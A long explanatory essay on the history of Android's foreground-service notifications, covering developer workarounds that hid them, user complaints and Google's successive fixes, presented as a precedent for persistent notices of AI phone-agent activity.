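# Android's foreground-service notifications as a precedent for persistent notices of AI agent activity

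## Foreground services and the purpose of their notices

A foreground service is a part of an Android app that works without showing a screen. The operating system avoids shutting it down because the user is supposed to know it is running. Since Android 2.0 in 2009, Google has required every foreground service to show a notification that tells the user this. Music players, navigation apps and fitness trackers all show these notifications, which normally stay up for as long as the work continues.

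### Why Android shuts apps down

A phone has too little memory to keep running every app its owner has opened. Each app normally runs in its own process, the operating system's unit for a running program. Android, rather than the app, decides how long that process runs, based on which parts of the app are running, how much they matter to the user and how much memory is left, according to *process lifecycle* in Google's Android Developers documentation for programmers.

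When the user leaves an app, Android keeps it in memory as a "cached" process so that switching back is quick, and kills it when something else needs the memory. This is routine on a healthy phone. *Service API changes starting with Android 2.0* (Android Developers Blog, 2010) gives the example of a phone with about 38 megabytes free, 114 megabytes in 25 background processes that the system could kill at any moment, and 32 megabytes in three processes that it had to keep.

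To choose what to kill, Android sorts processes into four levels.

| Level | What puts a process there | When Android kills it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | The user is interacting with its screen, or it is in the middle of handling a system event | Only as a last resort |
| Visible | Its screen is still partly in view, or it is running a foreground service | Only to keep foreground processes alive |
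| Service | It is running an ordinary service | When memory cannot hold all the foreground and visible processes |
| Cached | Nothing in it is in use at present | Whenever memory runs short |

Despite its name, a foreground service raises its process only to the "visible" level, one below "foreground". Its notification is the only thing it shows on the screen, but the idea is that Android should treat work the user knows about as if the user could see it.

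### How a service asks to be spared

In Android, a service is a part of an app that works without showing a screen. It might upload a photo or play a song. Once started, it runs until it stops itself or another part of an app stops it, even if the screen that launched it has closed. Android Developers' *Services overview* warns programmers to manage services carefully, since they can run "without the user being aware".

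Android treats an app running even an ordinary service as doing something useful, so it is less likely to kill that app than a cached one. This protection is weak, because Android may demote the process to the cached level after about half an hour. Android may also restart a killed service once memory is available again, but any music it was playing will still have been interrupted.

A service can request foreground status to make Android less likely to kill it when memory runs short. According to comments in the Android Open Source Project's code, this status is only for services whose death would disrupt the user, such as one playing background music. The comments say that other services can be killed "without too much harm" when the phone needs memory, for example to display a large web page. Foreground status also gives the process higher priority for processor time.

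Google has reason to limit foreground services. Other apps cannot use the memory held by a process that the system will not kill, so too many such processes slow the phone down, and they also reduce battery life. Smyth (2018), in *Effective foreground services on Android*, set out Google's conditions for using one: the task must be immediate, important enough that it has to finish, perceptible to the user (usually because the user started it), and have a definite beginning and end. Completing a purchase, tracking a run and logging a night's sleep all qualify, but passively following the user's location does not. Smyth advises developers to treat wanting a service to stay alive permanently as a sign that a foreground service is the wrong tool.

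### A music player, from play to stop

Android Developers' *Launch a foreground service* describes two steps for starting a foreground service. When a user taps play in a music app, for example, the app calls startForegroundService(), which despite its name starts an ordinary service. The service then has five seconds to call startForeground(), which promotes it to a foreground service. This second call gives the system the notification to display, a number to identify it and, on recent Android versions, the type of work, which here is media playback.

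Google's Media3 library builds the notification for the developer automatically. According to Android Developers' *Background playback with a MediaSessionService*, it shows the current song's title, artist and album art, along with playback buttons. The passenger can lock the phone or answer a message in another app while the music plays. They can skip a song from the notification, or with the buttons on a pair of headphones, without reopening the music app. Even if they swipe the app out of the list of recent apps, the service by default keeps running as long as something is playing.

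Then the passenger gets off the bus and pauses the music. After ten minutes without further interaction, the library takes the service out of the foreground state, and Android can then destroy it. An app can also stop its service directly, which also removes the notice.

The notice matches the work less closely than this case suggests. Android Developers' *Stop a foreground service* explains that a developer can take a service out of the foreground and leave it running. The same call can remove the notice, so the work continues with only the ordinary protection and no notice. A notice can also outlast its service, because Android's code includan option to detach the notification and leave it on display after the service ends. Strictly speaking, the notice tracks the service's protected status, so a phone with no such notices may still be doing a lot of work in the background.

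### Where the notice appears and who can change it

A user might come across a foreground-service notice in two main places, the status bar and the notification drawer. A new notification normally appears first as a small icon in the status bar, the strip along the top of the screen. Swiping down from the top opens the drawer, a panel with a fuller entry for each notification, and dragging an entry down expands it to show more text and any buttons. The icon is visible during most use of the phone but gives almost no information, so a user has to open the drawer to learn more.

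An ongoing notification is one marked as describing something still in progress. Until Android 14, this mark generally stopped users from swiping the notification away, which made foreground-service notices persistent in practice. Google had begun to relax this restriction in Android 13, but the *Services overview* still describes the old behaviour, in which users cannot dismiss the notice while the service runs.

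Users can also control what they see through notification channels. Since Android 8, every notification has belonged to a channel, a category within an app that the user can silence or turn off separately. A music app might use one channel for playback and another for concert news, so that a listener can turn off only the concert news. On earlier versions, users could only manage all of an app's notifications together. Each channel also has a level of importance, which the user can change. The overview of notifications by Android Developers lists four levels, from "urgent", which makes a sound and briefly covers part of the screen, down to "low", which is silent and leaves no icon in the status bar. A notice at the lowest level is therefore easy to miss, and Google discourages developers from using one for a foreground service. The current guide from Android Developers suggests that if a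 task is so minor that developers would want a minimum-priority notification, they probably need some other kind of background work.

Notification access is a permission that lets one app act on other apps' notifications. Android Developers' *NotificationListenerService* lists what the permission allows, including reading the notifications on display, dismissing them and snoozing them for a set time. Users can withdraw the permission in Settings, even from an app that the device's maker has designated as a listener by default, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Notification access and notification listener policy*.

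An app's target API level is the Android version its developer declares it was built for, written as a number (Android 12 is level 31). Google applies some changes to every app on a phone that runs a new version, but many new rules apply only to apps that target that version. For instance, apps that target level 31 or higher mostly cannot start a foreground service while they are in the background, but an app on the same phone that declares a lower level is exempt. This keeps old apps working, but it also lets apps avoid new rules. Patsakis and Alepis (2018), in *Knock-Knock*, a study of attacks that use Android notifications, pointed out that a malicious app could target a lower level in order to draw over other apps' screens without the user's consent. A change to the rules for notices may therefore take years to reach all the apps on a phone.

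### Three jobs for one notice

A foreground-service notice can show the user that something is running and offer a way to stop it. It can also discourage developers from running needless background work, because users will see the notice. A notice may serve one of these purposes well and another badly.

Google stated the first two purposes from the start. In *Fix issue #2047139*, the note filed with the change to Android's code, the engineer Dianne Hackborn described the new persistent notification as "allowing the user to know about and control" the service. The company's 2010 blog post gave the same two reasons. Google's current guide expands on the first, saying the notice should make people aware that the app is using system resources as well as performing a task.

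A notice informs users only if it is displayed, they look at it, and it is accurate. Its accuracy depends heavily on the developer. Smyth asked for a title and description that accurately reflect the work, but the app supplies both, so a developer can make the description vague or flattering. Android fills in the app's name, but that can mislead too. Patsakis and Alepis described an attack in which a harmless-seeming "BobApp" renames itself "PayPal" in an automatic update and copies its icon from the real PayPal app on the same phone. They were writing about password theft, and few developers would go that far.

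Stopping the work raises a similar difficulty. Smyth's guidance was that the notification must offer a way to cancel, which can be part of the normal controls, as when stopping a song also stops the playback service. Such a button lets the app finish tidily, but the developer decides what it does, so Android has also had its own controls outside the notice. Version 2.0 added a Running Services screen in Settings where the user could pick a service and stop it, and Android 13 added a list of active apps with a Stop button for each. The notice still matters because people seldom go through Settings to stop something they do not know is running.

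The evidence that Google intended the third job is weaker. It comes mainly from an outside interpretation, CommonsWare's *Notifications, Foreground Services, and Android 4.3* (2013). CommonsWare, which publishes guides for Android programmers, described the notification as what an app gives in exchange for being hard to kill, and reported an expectation that the requirement would limit foreground services to apps that truly needed them. Hackborn's note offers some support. Hackborn begins by complaining that developers were seriously abusing the earlier way of asking for protection, which did not require a notification. A compulsory notice makes more sense as a remedy for that abuse if developers would rather not show one.

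CommonsWare's three groups of foreground services show how notices could deter unjustified ones. Some services complete a single transaction, and their notices disappear before anyone minds. Others do something the user asked for, such as playing music, and their notices are useful because they lead back to the app and its stop button. The rest are meant to run indefinitely, so their notices never go away. If users object to a permanent icon, the notice will most deter the developers with the least justification for running a service, as it should.

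The difficulty is that the notice burdens users first, by cluttering their screens, and affects developers only through complaints and lost installations. CommonsWare advised developers to offer a setting that let users decide whether a protected service was worth the notification. Where users can simply hide the notice, developers mostly avoid those consequences, and users no longer see the information it contains.

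A phone agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating apps on a phone. Like a music player, it can keep working while its user attends to something else, but it may make no sound to alert the user that it is running. A persistent indicator, a sign that stays visible for as long as an activity lasts, is an obvious way to disclose what the agent is doing, and some phone agents already show one. Android's long experience with a compulsory notice offers evidence about whether people would see an agent notice, whether they could use it to stop the agent, and whether having to show it would restrain the companies that build agents.

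## 2009 to 2013: the notice becomes compulsory and developers evade it

Before Android 2.0, a developer could protect a service by calling setForeground(true). Android then treated the service's process like the app on the screen, which made it almost impossible to kill. According to the Android Developers Blog in February 2010, Google had always intended developers to show an ongoing notification at the same time. But the notification needed a separate call, which developers could leave out.

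Google had barely advertised setForeground() because most apps should not use it, but developers found it anyway. While Google was finishing Android 1.6, its engineers saw more and more apps misusing the call, but it was too late to change how it worked in that release. Ordinary services were also competing for memory, and some of them were running by accident. Android might kill a service halfway through a task and restart it later without repeating the original instruction, which left it in memory with no work to do and nothing to stop it.

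Users had noticed the problem early. The first Android phone, the T-Mobile G1, came out in October 2008. Mark Murphy of CommonsWare recalled that the first "task killers", apps for shutting down other apps, appeared within a month or two.

### One call for protection and notice

Hackborn's change for Android 2.0 made setForeground() do nothing. Its replacement, startForeground(), required an app to supply a notice when it asked for protection. The app could give up that protection by calling stopForeground().

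Android, rather than the app, then displayed the notification. According to the Android Developers Blog, this let the system guarantee that the notification stayed up while the service was in the foreground and disappeared when the service ended. Previously, developers had to coordinate the two themselves. The post's sample code for older phones removes the notification before giving up the service's foreground status, because Android could otherwise kill the process between the two steps and leave a notification for a service that no longer existed.

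Google disabled setForeground() for all apps, including old ones, so an app that depended on it lost its protection until its developer added a notification. The same release changed how Android restarts services, but Google kept the old restart behaviour for apps that targeted earlier versions. Google was more cautious about enforcing the notice requirement in 2013, when it again found many apps holding protection without a notice.

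### The Running Services screen

The Running Services screen in Android 2.0 let users see which services were running. It grouped them by process and showed each process's memory use and each service's running time. An example on the Android Developers Blog had three entries. GTalkService, part of Google's own set of apps, had been running for 3 hours and 55 minutes in a process using 6.8 megabytes. A service from the Phonebook app had also been running since the phone started, in a process using 4 megabytes. The third entry was an on-screen keyboard that the user had switched to about four minutes earlier.

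Tapping a service that an app had explicitly started opened a dialog with the option to stop it. The keyboard was running because the user had selected it, so tapping it opened the input settings instead. Google hoped the screen would replace task killers for most people. It stopped individual services and avoided the system's "force stop" function, which could break apps in unexpected ways. The post also warned developers that users could now stop their services, and that their apps had to handle this.

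The screen listed ordinary services as well as foreground ones, so it was broader than the active apps list in Android 13, which covers foreground services (Android Open Source Project, *Task Manager*). A user who checked the screen could probably also have found a service whose developer had hidden its notice. Some of the information was hard to understand, though, and the post described the memory figures along the bottom as "obscure".

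### Why some developers wanted no notice

Murphy's three kinds of foreground service help explain who objected to the new rule. The notice suits short transactions and work the user started, because its appearance and disappearance show the user when each one begins and ends.

The notice for a service meant to run forever looks the same every day, and the user may have no reason to stop the service unless they want to give up the app. Yet these services hold memory for the longest, so the case for disclosing them is strongest. CommonsWare called the everlasting service a bad design pattern that had existed since Android 1.0.

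Some everlasting services have a good reason to exist. Murphy accepted that internet-calling apps might need foreground status. In the user-forum post *Notification bug on 4.3*, Ribs85 (2013) described a call-control app that "does an important job" but showed an unwelcome constant notification. Ribs85 had turned off the notification and kept the app.

Developers often said that they were hiding notices because users had asked them to. This argument recurs in a long discussion on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, that began when Pratama (2012) asked how to keep a media player running in the foreground without a notification. One developer replied that test groups had requested this for a product, and feared that the notification bar would otherwise "look like a Christmas tree". Another pointed out that some companies build apps only for their own staff. Kristopher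 Micinski disagreed, arguing that users need to know what might be draining their battery. Micinski added that users usually do not know what is best for them, a view that fits poorly with a rule meant to give them information and control.

Other motives had less to do with users. According to CommonsWare, some developers relied on foreground status because they had not fixed bugs that appeared when Android killed and restarted their apps. Others kept a service running to detect when the screen turned on or off, an optimisation whose benefit Murphy suspected few had measured. Some developers did not know that their apps were using foreground status. Lammertsma (2013), in *Persistent notification of running app on Android 4.3*, traced an unexplained notice to RoboSpice, a third-party code library that the app used.

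### How apps hid the notice

The new call required a notification but did not make sure that Android could display it. One part of the system granted the protection, and another displayed the notice. Android silently ignored any notification without an icon, according to code comments in Hackborn's *Fix issue #8798662*. An app could therefore supply a notification with no icon and receive the protection without showing the user anything.

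Android was already supposed to crash an app that posted a broken notification, according to the Android engineer Sandler in *Fix crash when startForeground posts a broken Notification*. But Android posted foreground-service notifications on the app's behalf, so at first it attributed the error to itself and crashed its own central process. Sandler's fix passed along the app's identity so that the app would crash instead. A notification without an icon did not trigger a crash because Android's rules treated it as a valid request to show nothing.

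One reply in Pratama's discussion reported using a diagnostic command to confirm that the trick gave a service on Android 2.3 foreground status without displaying a notice. Murphy wrote that the trick had become common knowledge on Stack Overflow, and that Google never acknowledged the report he filed about it in 2012. Another suggestion there, giving the notification the number zero, also hid the notice, but a developer who later tested it on Android 4.0.2 to 7.1 found that the service never received foreground status.

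### Android 4.3 writes the missing notice

By 2013, Google had decided to stop apps from avoiding the notice by supplying an invalid notification. It first planned to make startForeground() fail in such cases, which would have crashed the app. Google dropped the plan because too many apps were using the trick, according to Android Police's *Android engineer explains why some apps suddenly have persistent notifications* (2013). The crashes would also have affected users, many of whom didn't know anything was wrong.

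Android 4.3, released in July 2013, took a milder approach. When a foreground service's notification had no icon, the system used the app's icon and wrote the rest of the notice itself. The title was the app's name followed by "is running", and tapping the notice opened the app's page in Settings. Comments in Hackborn's code indicate that Android was meant to keep the service out of the foreground if it could not find the details it needed to build this notice.

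An early version of the notice repeated in its second line that the app was "currently running". Sandler, in *Clean up language in forced foreground service notifications*, replaced this with "Touch for more information or to stop the app". The early version also kept any custom layout the app supplied, so a developer could still have made the notice invisible by supplying an empty layout. Sandler removed that option and wrote of the system's version, "this is the notification you will get, period."

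Google was less strict about notifications that had nothing to do with foreground services. Some apps, for instance, turned on the phone's notification light by posting a notification without an icon. Sandler (2013) called this "WRONG WRONG WRONG" in *Temporarily restore some support for icon==0 notifications*, but allowed it for the time being because apps relied on it.

Android Police's *Android 4.3's new notification service* (2013) reported that Google had warned the maker of Light Flow, an app that responds to other apps' notifications, that foreground apps would need an icon in the status bar. Light Flow added a permanent icon before Android 4.3 came out, and Droid Life's *Light Flow Update Teases New Version of Android* took the app's explanation for the icon as a clue about the next release.

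Hackborn explained the aim in a post that CommonsWare quoted. Users would know what was going on, and "the app doesn't have incentive any more to do this." Developers who left out the notice would now get a blunt one written by Google, so they had more reason to write a proper one. Murphy thought this was better than crashing the apps. Lammertsma saw an element of "public shaming" in it, and Android Police expected developers to change their apps once users complained or left.

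### Complaints, and a box that stopped working

Many users first learned of the change when an unfamiliar notice appeared. In the forum thread *anyone get notifications when a app is running?* (mattatwar1), one user passed on an email from an app's developer, who blamed Android 4.3's new design and promised a fix. On 29 July, Buchtič (2013) reported in *EMS for Android* that the security company ESET's app was showing two icons, one of them the system's. ESET also described this as an issue with Android, and on 2 September it still could not say when a fix would arrive.

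Other users were pleased. When VashHT complained in *Audible in 4.3, getting 3 notifications all the time?* of three identical notices from the audiobook app Audible, one person who replied welcomed them, seeing no reason for Audible to keep running when it was not playing or downloading anything. Another observed that Google was showing people which apps were still running when they thought they had closed them. The notice worked for these users, who learned something they had not known and would not have looked for.

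The angriest complaints were about losing control. Users could normally silence an app by unticking a "Show notifications" box in its settings, but on Android 4.3 this did not hide foreground-service notices. Murphy connected this to the campaign against hidden services. He thought it would cause "justified consternation", and suggested that one could argue for exempting apps that used very little memory, perhaps less than 1% of the phone's total. In the thread that Ribs85 started, one participant asked how anyone could call it a bug when Google had said the change was deliberate. Ribs85 thought Google had broken something while fixing another problem.

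Android's code supports Ribs85's account. Sandler's code record in the Android Open Source Project, *Do not block notifications or toasts for SYSTEM_UID or PHONE_UID*, describes a change to the development branch for Android 4.3. Android had been blocking the brief messages that appear when a user enters a SIM card's PIN, and the engineers fixed this by exempting every message the system sent. Because the system also posted foreground-service notices on behalf of apps, the exemption covered those too.

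Google later let users block these notices again. Android Open Source Project's *Allow the user to block notifications for foreground services* made Android check the identity of the app behind the notice instead of the system process that posted it. The SIM messages stayed exempt from blocking. The unblockable notice therefore seems to have been a side effect, and it is weak evidence that Google ever meant to override users who had chosen to hide a notice.

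### What the repair could not catch

The fallback quickly changed some developers' behaviour. A participant in Ribs85's thread said that several apps had shown the new notices after the update but stopped within a couple of days, as their developers released new versions. This is one person's experience, and other developers, such as ESET, took longer. It is also unclear what the developers changed. Android Police reported that the maker of Network Monitor Mini Pro had fixed the problem. A user of Network Monitor Mini, replying to gone down south in *So, what's with these persistent notifications?*, said that an update had given it a black notification that was present but "invisible".

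Android 4.3 checked only whether the notification had an icon, so a black or transparent one would pass. Developers also soon found a way to remove a valid notice after Android had displayed it. By mid-August 2013, a reply in Pratama's discussion described starting two foreground services that shared one notification. When the first service stopped, Android removed the notification, and the second kept running with foreground protection but no notice. In 2014, Hackborn warned developers in the same discussion to assume that this would not work in future versions. Hackborn (2016) fixed it in *Fix issue #29506774*, which stopped Android from removing a notification that another foreground service was still using. The fix reached phones with Android 7.1.

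If an app writes the notice of its own activity, the operating system needs a fallback notice for when the app's is missing. Android had no fallback from 2009 to 2013, so an app could technically meet the requirement while its user saw nothing. The two-service trick lasted three years longer because Android showed its fallback only when an app's notice had no icon, and did not check whether each protected service still had a notice on display.

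## 2017 and 2018: Android 8 shows more notices and users hide them

Before 2017, a developer could avoid the notice by using an ordinary service, which could run for hours without the user knowing if the phone had enough free memory. Google largely removed this option in Android 8 (Oreo), released in August 2017.

Google announced the change in March 2017 and gave battery life and responsiveness as the reasons (Android Developers Blog, 2017). Android 8 would put new limits on background services, location updates and implicit broadcasts, which are system-wide announcements that can wake many apps at once. The limit on services affected notices most.

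According to Android Developers, an app that leaves the foreground can keep using ordinary services for "several minutes". Android then treats the app as idle and stops those services, as if the app had stopped them itself. In CommonsWare's *Long-Running Background Tasks* (2017), the slides for a talk that August, Mark Murphy put the real figure at about one minute. A few events, such as the arrival of a text message, briefly lift this limit. Android exempts foreground services because they are "more noticeable to the user".

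Google wanted developers to replace most ordinary services with scheduled jobs, which Android runs when conditions on the phone are suitable. In Google's example, Android wakes a photo app now and then to check the server for new pictures from friends, and the app then quits instead of keeping a service running. This works for short tasks that can wait, but not for an app that has to stay connected to a watch. For continuous work, Murphy called a foreground service the "simple solution", but admitted that it would not please developers who wanted to keep the screen uncluttered or hide the service from users.

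Developers could also postpone the problem by targeting an older version of Android. By default, the limits covered only apps that targeted Android 8 (level 26), although users could impose them on any app in Settings. Murphy suggested staying below that level until a better workaround turned up. That option ended in November 2018, when Google stopped accepting new apps and updates that targeted older versions. Kustom's *Persistent Notification*, a help page for an app that puts custom clocks and widgets on the home screen, cited that deadline as the reason for the app's new notice. Kustom had to redraw its clock every minute while the screen was on, so it could not rely on a scheduled job.

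The same page explained that users could turn the notice off or, as Kustom preferred, exempt the app from Android's battery optimisation, which let it do the same work without a notice. Kustom said the app's battery use was close to zero either way. The notice therefore depended on how Android's rules classified the app, and was a poor indicator of how much the app was doing.

KDE Connect, an app that links a phone to a computer, also had to add a notice for Android 8. mtijink (2017), in *Add a foreground notification to the background service*, added it in November and saw some value in it, since users would always know that the app was running and which devices it had connected. But mtijink gave it minimum priority, which put it at the bottom of the notification drawer and showed no icon when the drawer was closed. When the notice reached test users in May 2018, a bug made some phones sound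 or vibrate each time the app woke up. Users asked how to turn the notice off, and a developer replied that it had to stay but that on Android 8 they could hide it without losing the app's other notifications. Vaca (2018) wrote in *Disable permanent status notification*, "Some people seem to be annoyed with it," and suggested dropping it on phones with older versions of Android.

### Five seconds to supply a notice

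Android 8 also changed how a foreground service starts. An app in the background could no longer start an ordinary service and then promote it to the foreground, so Google added startForegroundService(). After an app calls this method, the service has five seconds to supply its notice through startForeground(). If it misses the deadline, Android stops the service and marks the app as "not responding", as it does when an app freezes.

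Murphy's slides hinted at a gap in this arrangement, because a service that finished within a few seconds might never supply a notice. But CommonsWare's *ACTION_BOOT_COMPLETED, IntentService, and Android 8.0* (2017) had already shown the fatal error that Android logged when an app made the first call and skipped the second.

Apps had to supply a notice by the deadline, but users might still not see it. A developer could give the notice the lowest importance, as mtijink did, or the user could block it. Google responded to both problems by adding a second notice, which the system wrote and controlled.

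### "Running in the background"

The new notice began with Hackborn's code change *Work on issue #36891897*, which was meant to ensure that foreground services could not hide themselves. The change made Android track every app running a foreground service and list them in a single notification. Each app stayed on the list for at least 30 seconds, even if its service finished sooner. If the service ran while the screen was off, the 30 seconds began when the screen came back on.

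The public first saw the list in June 2017, in the third preview of Android 8. According to Schoon, in *Android O Developer Preview 3 has a persistent notification for background apps*, it sat minimised at the bottom of the drawer, and users could not swipe it away. Tapping it showed the names of the apps, and tapping a name opened that app's page in Settings, where the user could force the app to stop or check its battery use.

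Hackborn's version listed apps even if they were already showing their own notices. Sandler's *Hide redundant foreground service notifications* kept the system notice hidden if every app with a foreground service had at least one visible notice for it. The system notice still appeared if an app's notice had minimum importance, or if the user had blocked that notice or its channel. In *Add documentation for MIN notification interaction with fg services*, Hackborn told developers not to hide their notices by giving them minimum importance, because the system would then show a more prominent one.

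The fallback in Android 4.3 had checked only that a notice had an icon, while Android now checked whether the notice was on display. But Sandler's code counted apps rather than services, so an app running several foreground services needed only one visible notice. The code also checked only a notice's importance, so one with a vague description or a transparent icon would pass.

Sandler wrote that if even one app lacked a visible notice, the user would see "the whole dungeon", meaning the full list, which the engineers had nicknamed "Dianne's Dungeon". A watch app with a hidden notice could therefore cause the list to include a music player that was already showing its own controls.

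For a single app, the notice gave the app's name followed by "is running in the background". For several, it gave the number of apps and then their names. A line of text offered details on battery and data usage. The wording caused some confusion because Android's engineers call these "foreground" services. Translators had reported the phrase as unclear, and Hackborn, in *All kinds of little foreground services fixes*, added a comment for them conceding that the label was "perhaps confusingly" about foreground services. Sandler, in *Updates to Dianne's Dungeon*, added an icon like a heart monitor's trace and the oldest service's start time, to give users "some idea how long things have been this way".

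The system's notice showed only which app was running, not what it was doing. An app's own notice could name the connected watch or the song that was playing.

### Why users could not remove it

Android marked the notice as ongoing, so users could not swipe it away. Android Police reported that the notice's channel had a switch in the Android 8.0 settings, but that Google had locked it on, as it had the switches for the other system channels.

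Locking the fallback notice made sense, because if users or apps could hide it as easily as the notice it replaced, a service could still run with nothing on display. But people who had deliberately turned off an app's own notice now got a less informative one that they could not turn off. The unblockable notice in Android 4.3 had probably been a side effect of a repair to SIM-card messages, but the one in Android 8.0 was deliberate. Sandler, describing the change, specified that the system notice should appear when a user has blocked the app's.

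### Complaints and a hiding app

Complaints began with the preview. On 9 June, Android Authority hoped, in *Android O Developer Preview 3 adds useful-but-annoying notification for background apps* (2017), that the finished version would let users swipe the notice away or turn it off. By 21 July, users could hide it by connecting the phone to a computer and typing a command. *How to Hide the Persistent Notification for Background Apps in Android O* (2017), from the enthusiast site XDA Developers, gave the command, which stopped the Android system from posting any notifications, including the one for changing what a USB connection does. The article called this "a pretty drastic measure".

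Google released Android 8.0 without a way to turn off the system's "running in the background" notice. The apps that drew complaints were mostly ones people wanted to run all day. Android Authority's *Annoyed by that "running in the background" notification on Oreo?* (2017) mentioned smartwatch pairing apps, password managers and VPNs, which route a phone's internet traffic through a private connection. Android Police also named Tasker, which automates tasks on a phone. If one of these apps hid its own notice, the system notice stayed up for as long as the app ran.

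On 6 September, both sites reported that a developer called iboalali had released a free app, "Hide 'running in the background' Notification", to hide the notice. The user gave the app notification access and left it installed, and it snoozed the system notice for an extremely long time. Tasker users had already worked out this method. Android marked the notice as ongoing, so users could not swipe it away, but an app with notification access could still snooze it. The app's first version worked only on phones set to English, probably because it recognised the notice by its text.

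Users gave up some privacy by letting a stranger's app read their notifications in order to hide a notice about apps they already trusted. Android Central's *How to hide 'Apps are running in the background' notification on Oreo* recommended the app but noted that its source code was public, for anyone who "rightfully" wanted to check that it was safe.

### Android 8.1 unlocks the switch

In late October 2017, Google released a preview of Android 8.1 that let users turn off the notice. The new Pixel 2's version of Android 8.0 already had this option. Android 8.1 also changed the notice's wording.

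| | Android 8.0 | Android 8.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for one app | "[App] is running in the background" | "[App] is using battery" |
| Notice for several apps | "[Number] apps are running in the background" | "[Number] apps are using battery" |
| Name of the channel in Settings | Apps running in background | Apps consuming battery |
| Can the user swipe it away? | No | No |
| Can the user turn it off? | No, the switch is locked | Yes |

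To turn off the notice, a user could press and hold it until a switch appeared, or find the switch several screens deep in Settings, in the entry for "Android System". Android Authority's *Android 8.1 lets you disable those pesky ... notifications* (2017) said that the first method hid the notice for one app, while 9to5Google said that it turned off the notice altogether. 9to5Google appears to be right, because a copy of the code change kept by e Foundation, which develops its own version of Android, shows that Google unlocked one channel covering every app. If so, someone who turned off the notice because they were tired of seeing a VPN on the list would also miss any app added to it later.

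The new wording gave users a clearer reason to care, but it was easy to misread. Sandler's code displayed the notice when a foreground service lacked a visible notice of its own, regardless of how much power the app used. A harmless clock would get the same "using battery" notice as an app that was draining the battery.

Google also changed how Android treated apps' own notices. Reynolds's change, *Bump the importance of foreground service notis*, made Android raise a hidden foreground-service notice to low importance unless the user had chosen its level. In Reynolds's tests, the notice appeared if the app had blocked its own channel but stayed hidden if the user had blocked it. Hackborn's later change, *Work on issue #77931346*, made the first foreground-service notice in a channel appear whatever the user or the app had set. After that, Android followed the user's choice.

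This is a better rule than the one in Android 8.0, whose system notice did not distinguish between apps hiding their own notices and users hiding them. An app that hides its own notice deprives the user of information, but a user who hides it after seeing it once has already had the information and may no longer need it.

Some developers were slow to notice that low importance was now the minimum. Smyth explained this in guidance on the Android Developers Blog in December 2018. After reading it, the developers of the messaging app Briar realised that their own notice had minimum priority and was in a channel with no importance. In Briar's *Check whether ongoing notification's priority and importance need to be increased*, they planned to check whether this affected how Android treated their service.

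### Was the notice worth having?

How-To Geek defended the notice while explaining how to remove it. It argued that badly behaved apps could keep a phone from sleeping and drain its battery, and that users had no real way of knowing. (Android had included a Running Services screen since 2009, but users had to think to look for it.) Hiding the notice would do "nothing to solve the underlying issue", because the app would keep running until the user changed a setting or uninstalled it. How-To Geek accepted that a VPN had good reason to run continuously but thought many other apps did not.

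Others thought Google was really aiming the notices at developers. Android Authority wrote in October that Google had set out to "name and shame" apps that wasted power. Gadget Hacks' *Android 8.1 Oreo Lets You Hide 'Running in the Background'* suggested that because Google could not apply its new limits to apps that targeted older versions of Android, it had annoyed those apps' users so that they would pressure the developers.

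That theory fits the code badly. The system notice listed only apps with foreground services. An app that targeted an older version of Android could run an ordinary service for hours, which the new limits were meant to prevent, without ever being listed. But an app whose developer had updated it for Android 8 and moved its work into a foreground service could be listed if its own notice was hidden. The system notice did put pressure on developers to show a proper notice of their own, but it was a poor way to expose the apps that used the most battery.

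The case against the notice was that it mostly reported things people already knew. Android Central's writer complained of being told only that a music player was playing music, and of being shamed for wearing a Pebble Classic, an old smartwatch. The list was all-or-nothing, so the music player may have appeared because the watch app had no visible notice. In *Here's how to kill Android Oreo's annoying 'running in the background' notification*, Schoon called the notice a great idea in theory but "unwanted clutter" in practice.

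Both sides had a point, because they had different apps in mind. The notice was useful when it revealed an app the user did not expect to be running. But for anyone with a VPN or a smartwatch, the notice was always there, so an unexpected app changed only a number and a few words in an entry the user had probably stopped reading. Schoon and Android Central's writer had good reason to be annoyed, although by hiding the notice they also gave up the warning that How-To Geek valued.

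### How many people hid it?

The only available figures for the hiding app come from the tracking site AppGoblin. Its page *Hide"using battery"Notification*, which uses the app's later name, lists about 214,500 installations since September 2017 and 2,400 ratings averaging four stars out of five. AppGoblin estimates that about 6,400 people still use the app each month.

A couple of hundred thousand installations is a lot for an app that only hides one line in the notification drawer, but it is tiny compared with the many millions of people who used Android 8. Calculating the share of users who hid the notice would require knowing how many saw it. Many people would never have seen it, because their apps displayed proper notices of their own.

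The installation count also leaves out everyone who hid the notice with Tasker, the computer command or, from Android 8.1, Google's own switch. The switch was free, needed no extra permission and probably took most of the hiding app's potential users. The app still continued for some years. According to APKMirror's *What's new in Hide"using battery"Notification v1.9.3vc119*, its developer added support for Android 10 and 11 before warning people with newer versions to stop using it.

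Press complaints and apps for hiding the notice show what motivated users did, but not how common it was to hide it. The people who wrote about the notice were technology journalists and enthusiasts, many with Google's own phones. They had received Android 8 early and were more likely than most users to run automation tools or a VPN. Someone who ignored the notice, or who used it to find and remove a bad app, had little reason to write an article or install an app to hide it.

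Google does not appear to have published how many people turned off the "using battery" channel or blocked the notices of individual apps, though it could have counted both. It also seems not to have released any data on how often people tapped the notice and then stopped an app, which would have been the best evidence that the notice was working.

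## 2021 to 2023: the notice is delayed, made dismissible and backed by a list of active apps

From 2009 to 2018, Google mostly tried to keep foreground-service notices on the screen, but its next three changes made them less persistent. Android 12 delayed many notices, Android 13 let users swipe most of them away, and Android 14 extended this to nearly all the rest. To make up for the missing notices, Android 13 added a list of active apps with a button for stopping them.

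### Android 12 waits ten seconds

A foreground service that ran for only a few seconds used to make an icon appear in the status bar and vanish, often before the user could read the notice. Android 12, released in October 2021, delays many notices by up to ten seconds so that short jobs can finish without showing one. Tate wrote in *Defer FGS notification display for a few seconds* (FGS is short for foreground service) that the delay was meant to reduce disturbance to users.

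When a service enters the foreground, Android waits ten seconds and then shows the notice only if the service is still there, so a service that finishes in nine seconds never shows one. Tate's code blocks two obvious ways of extending the delay. If an app starts a second service while the first one's notice is waiting, the second notice is scheduled for the same time as the first. A service that leaves the foreground and comes back keeps its original display time.

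Some notices still appear at once. Android Developers' *Foreground services* lists four cases:

- The notice has action buttons, such as "Pause".
- The service's declared type is media playback, phone call or media projection, which means capturing or sharing the screen.
- The developer has categorised the notice as being about a call, navigation or media playback.
- The developer has asked for immediate display.

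Tate's code made another exception for services that communicate with a connected device, such as a watch, though this exception is not in the guide. By default, the delay applies only to apps that target Android 12 or higher.

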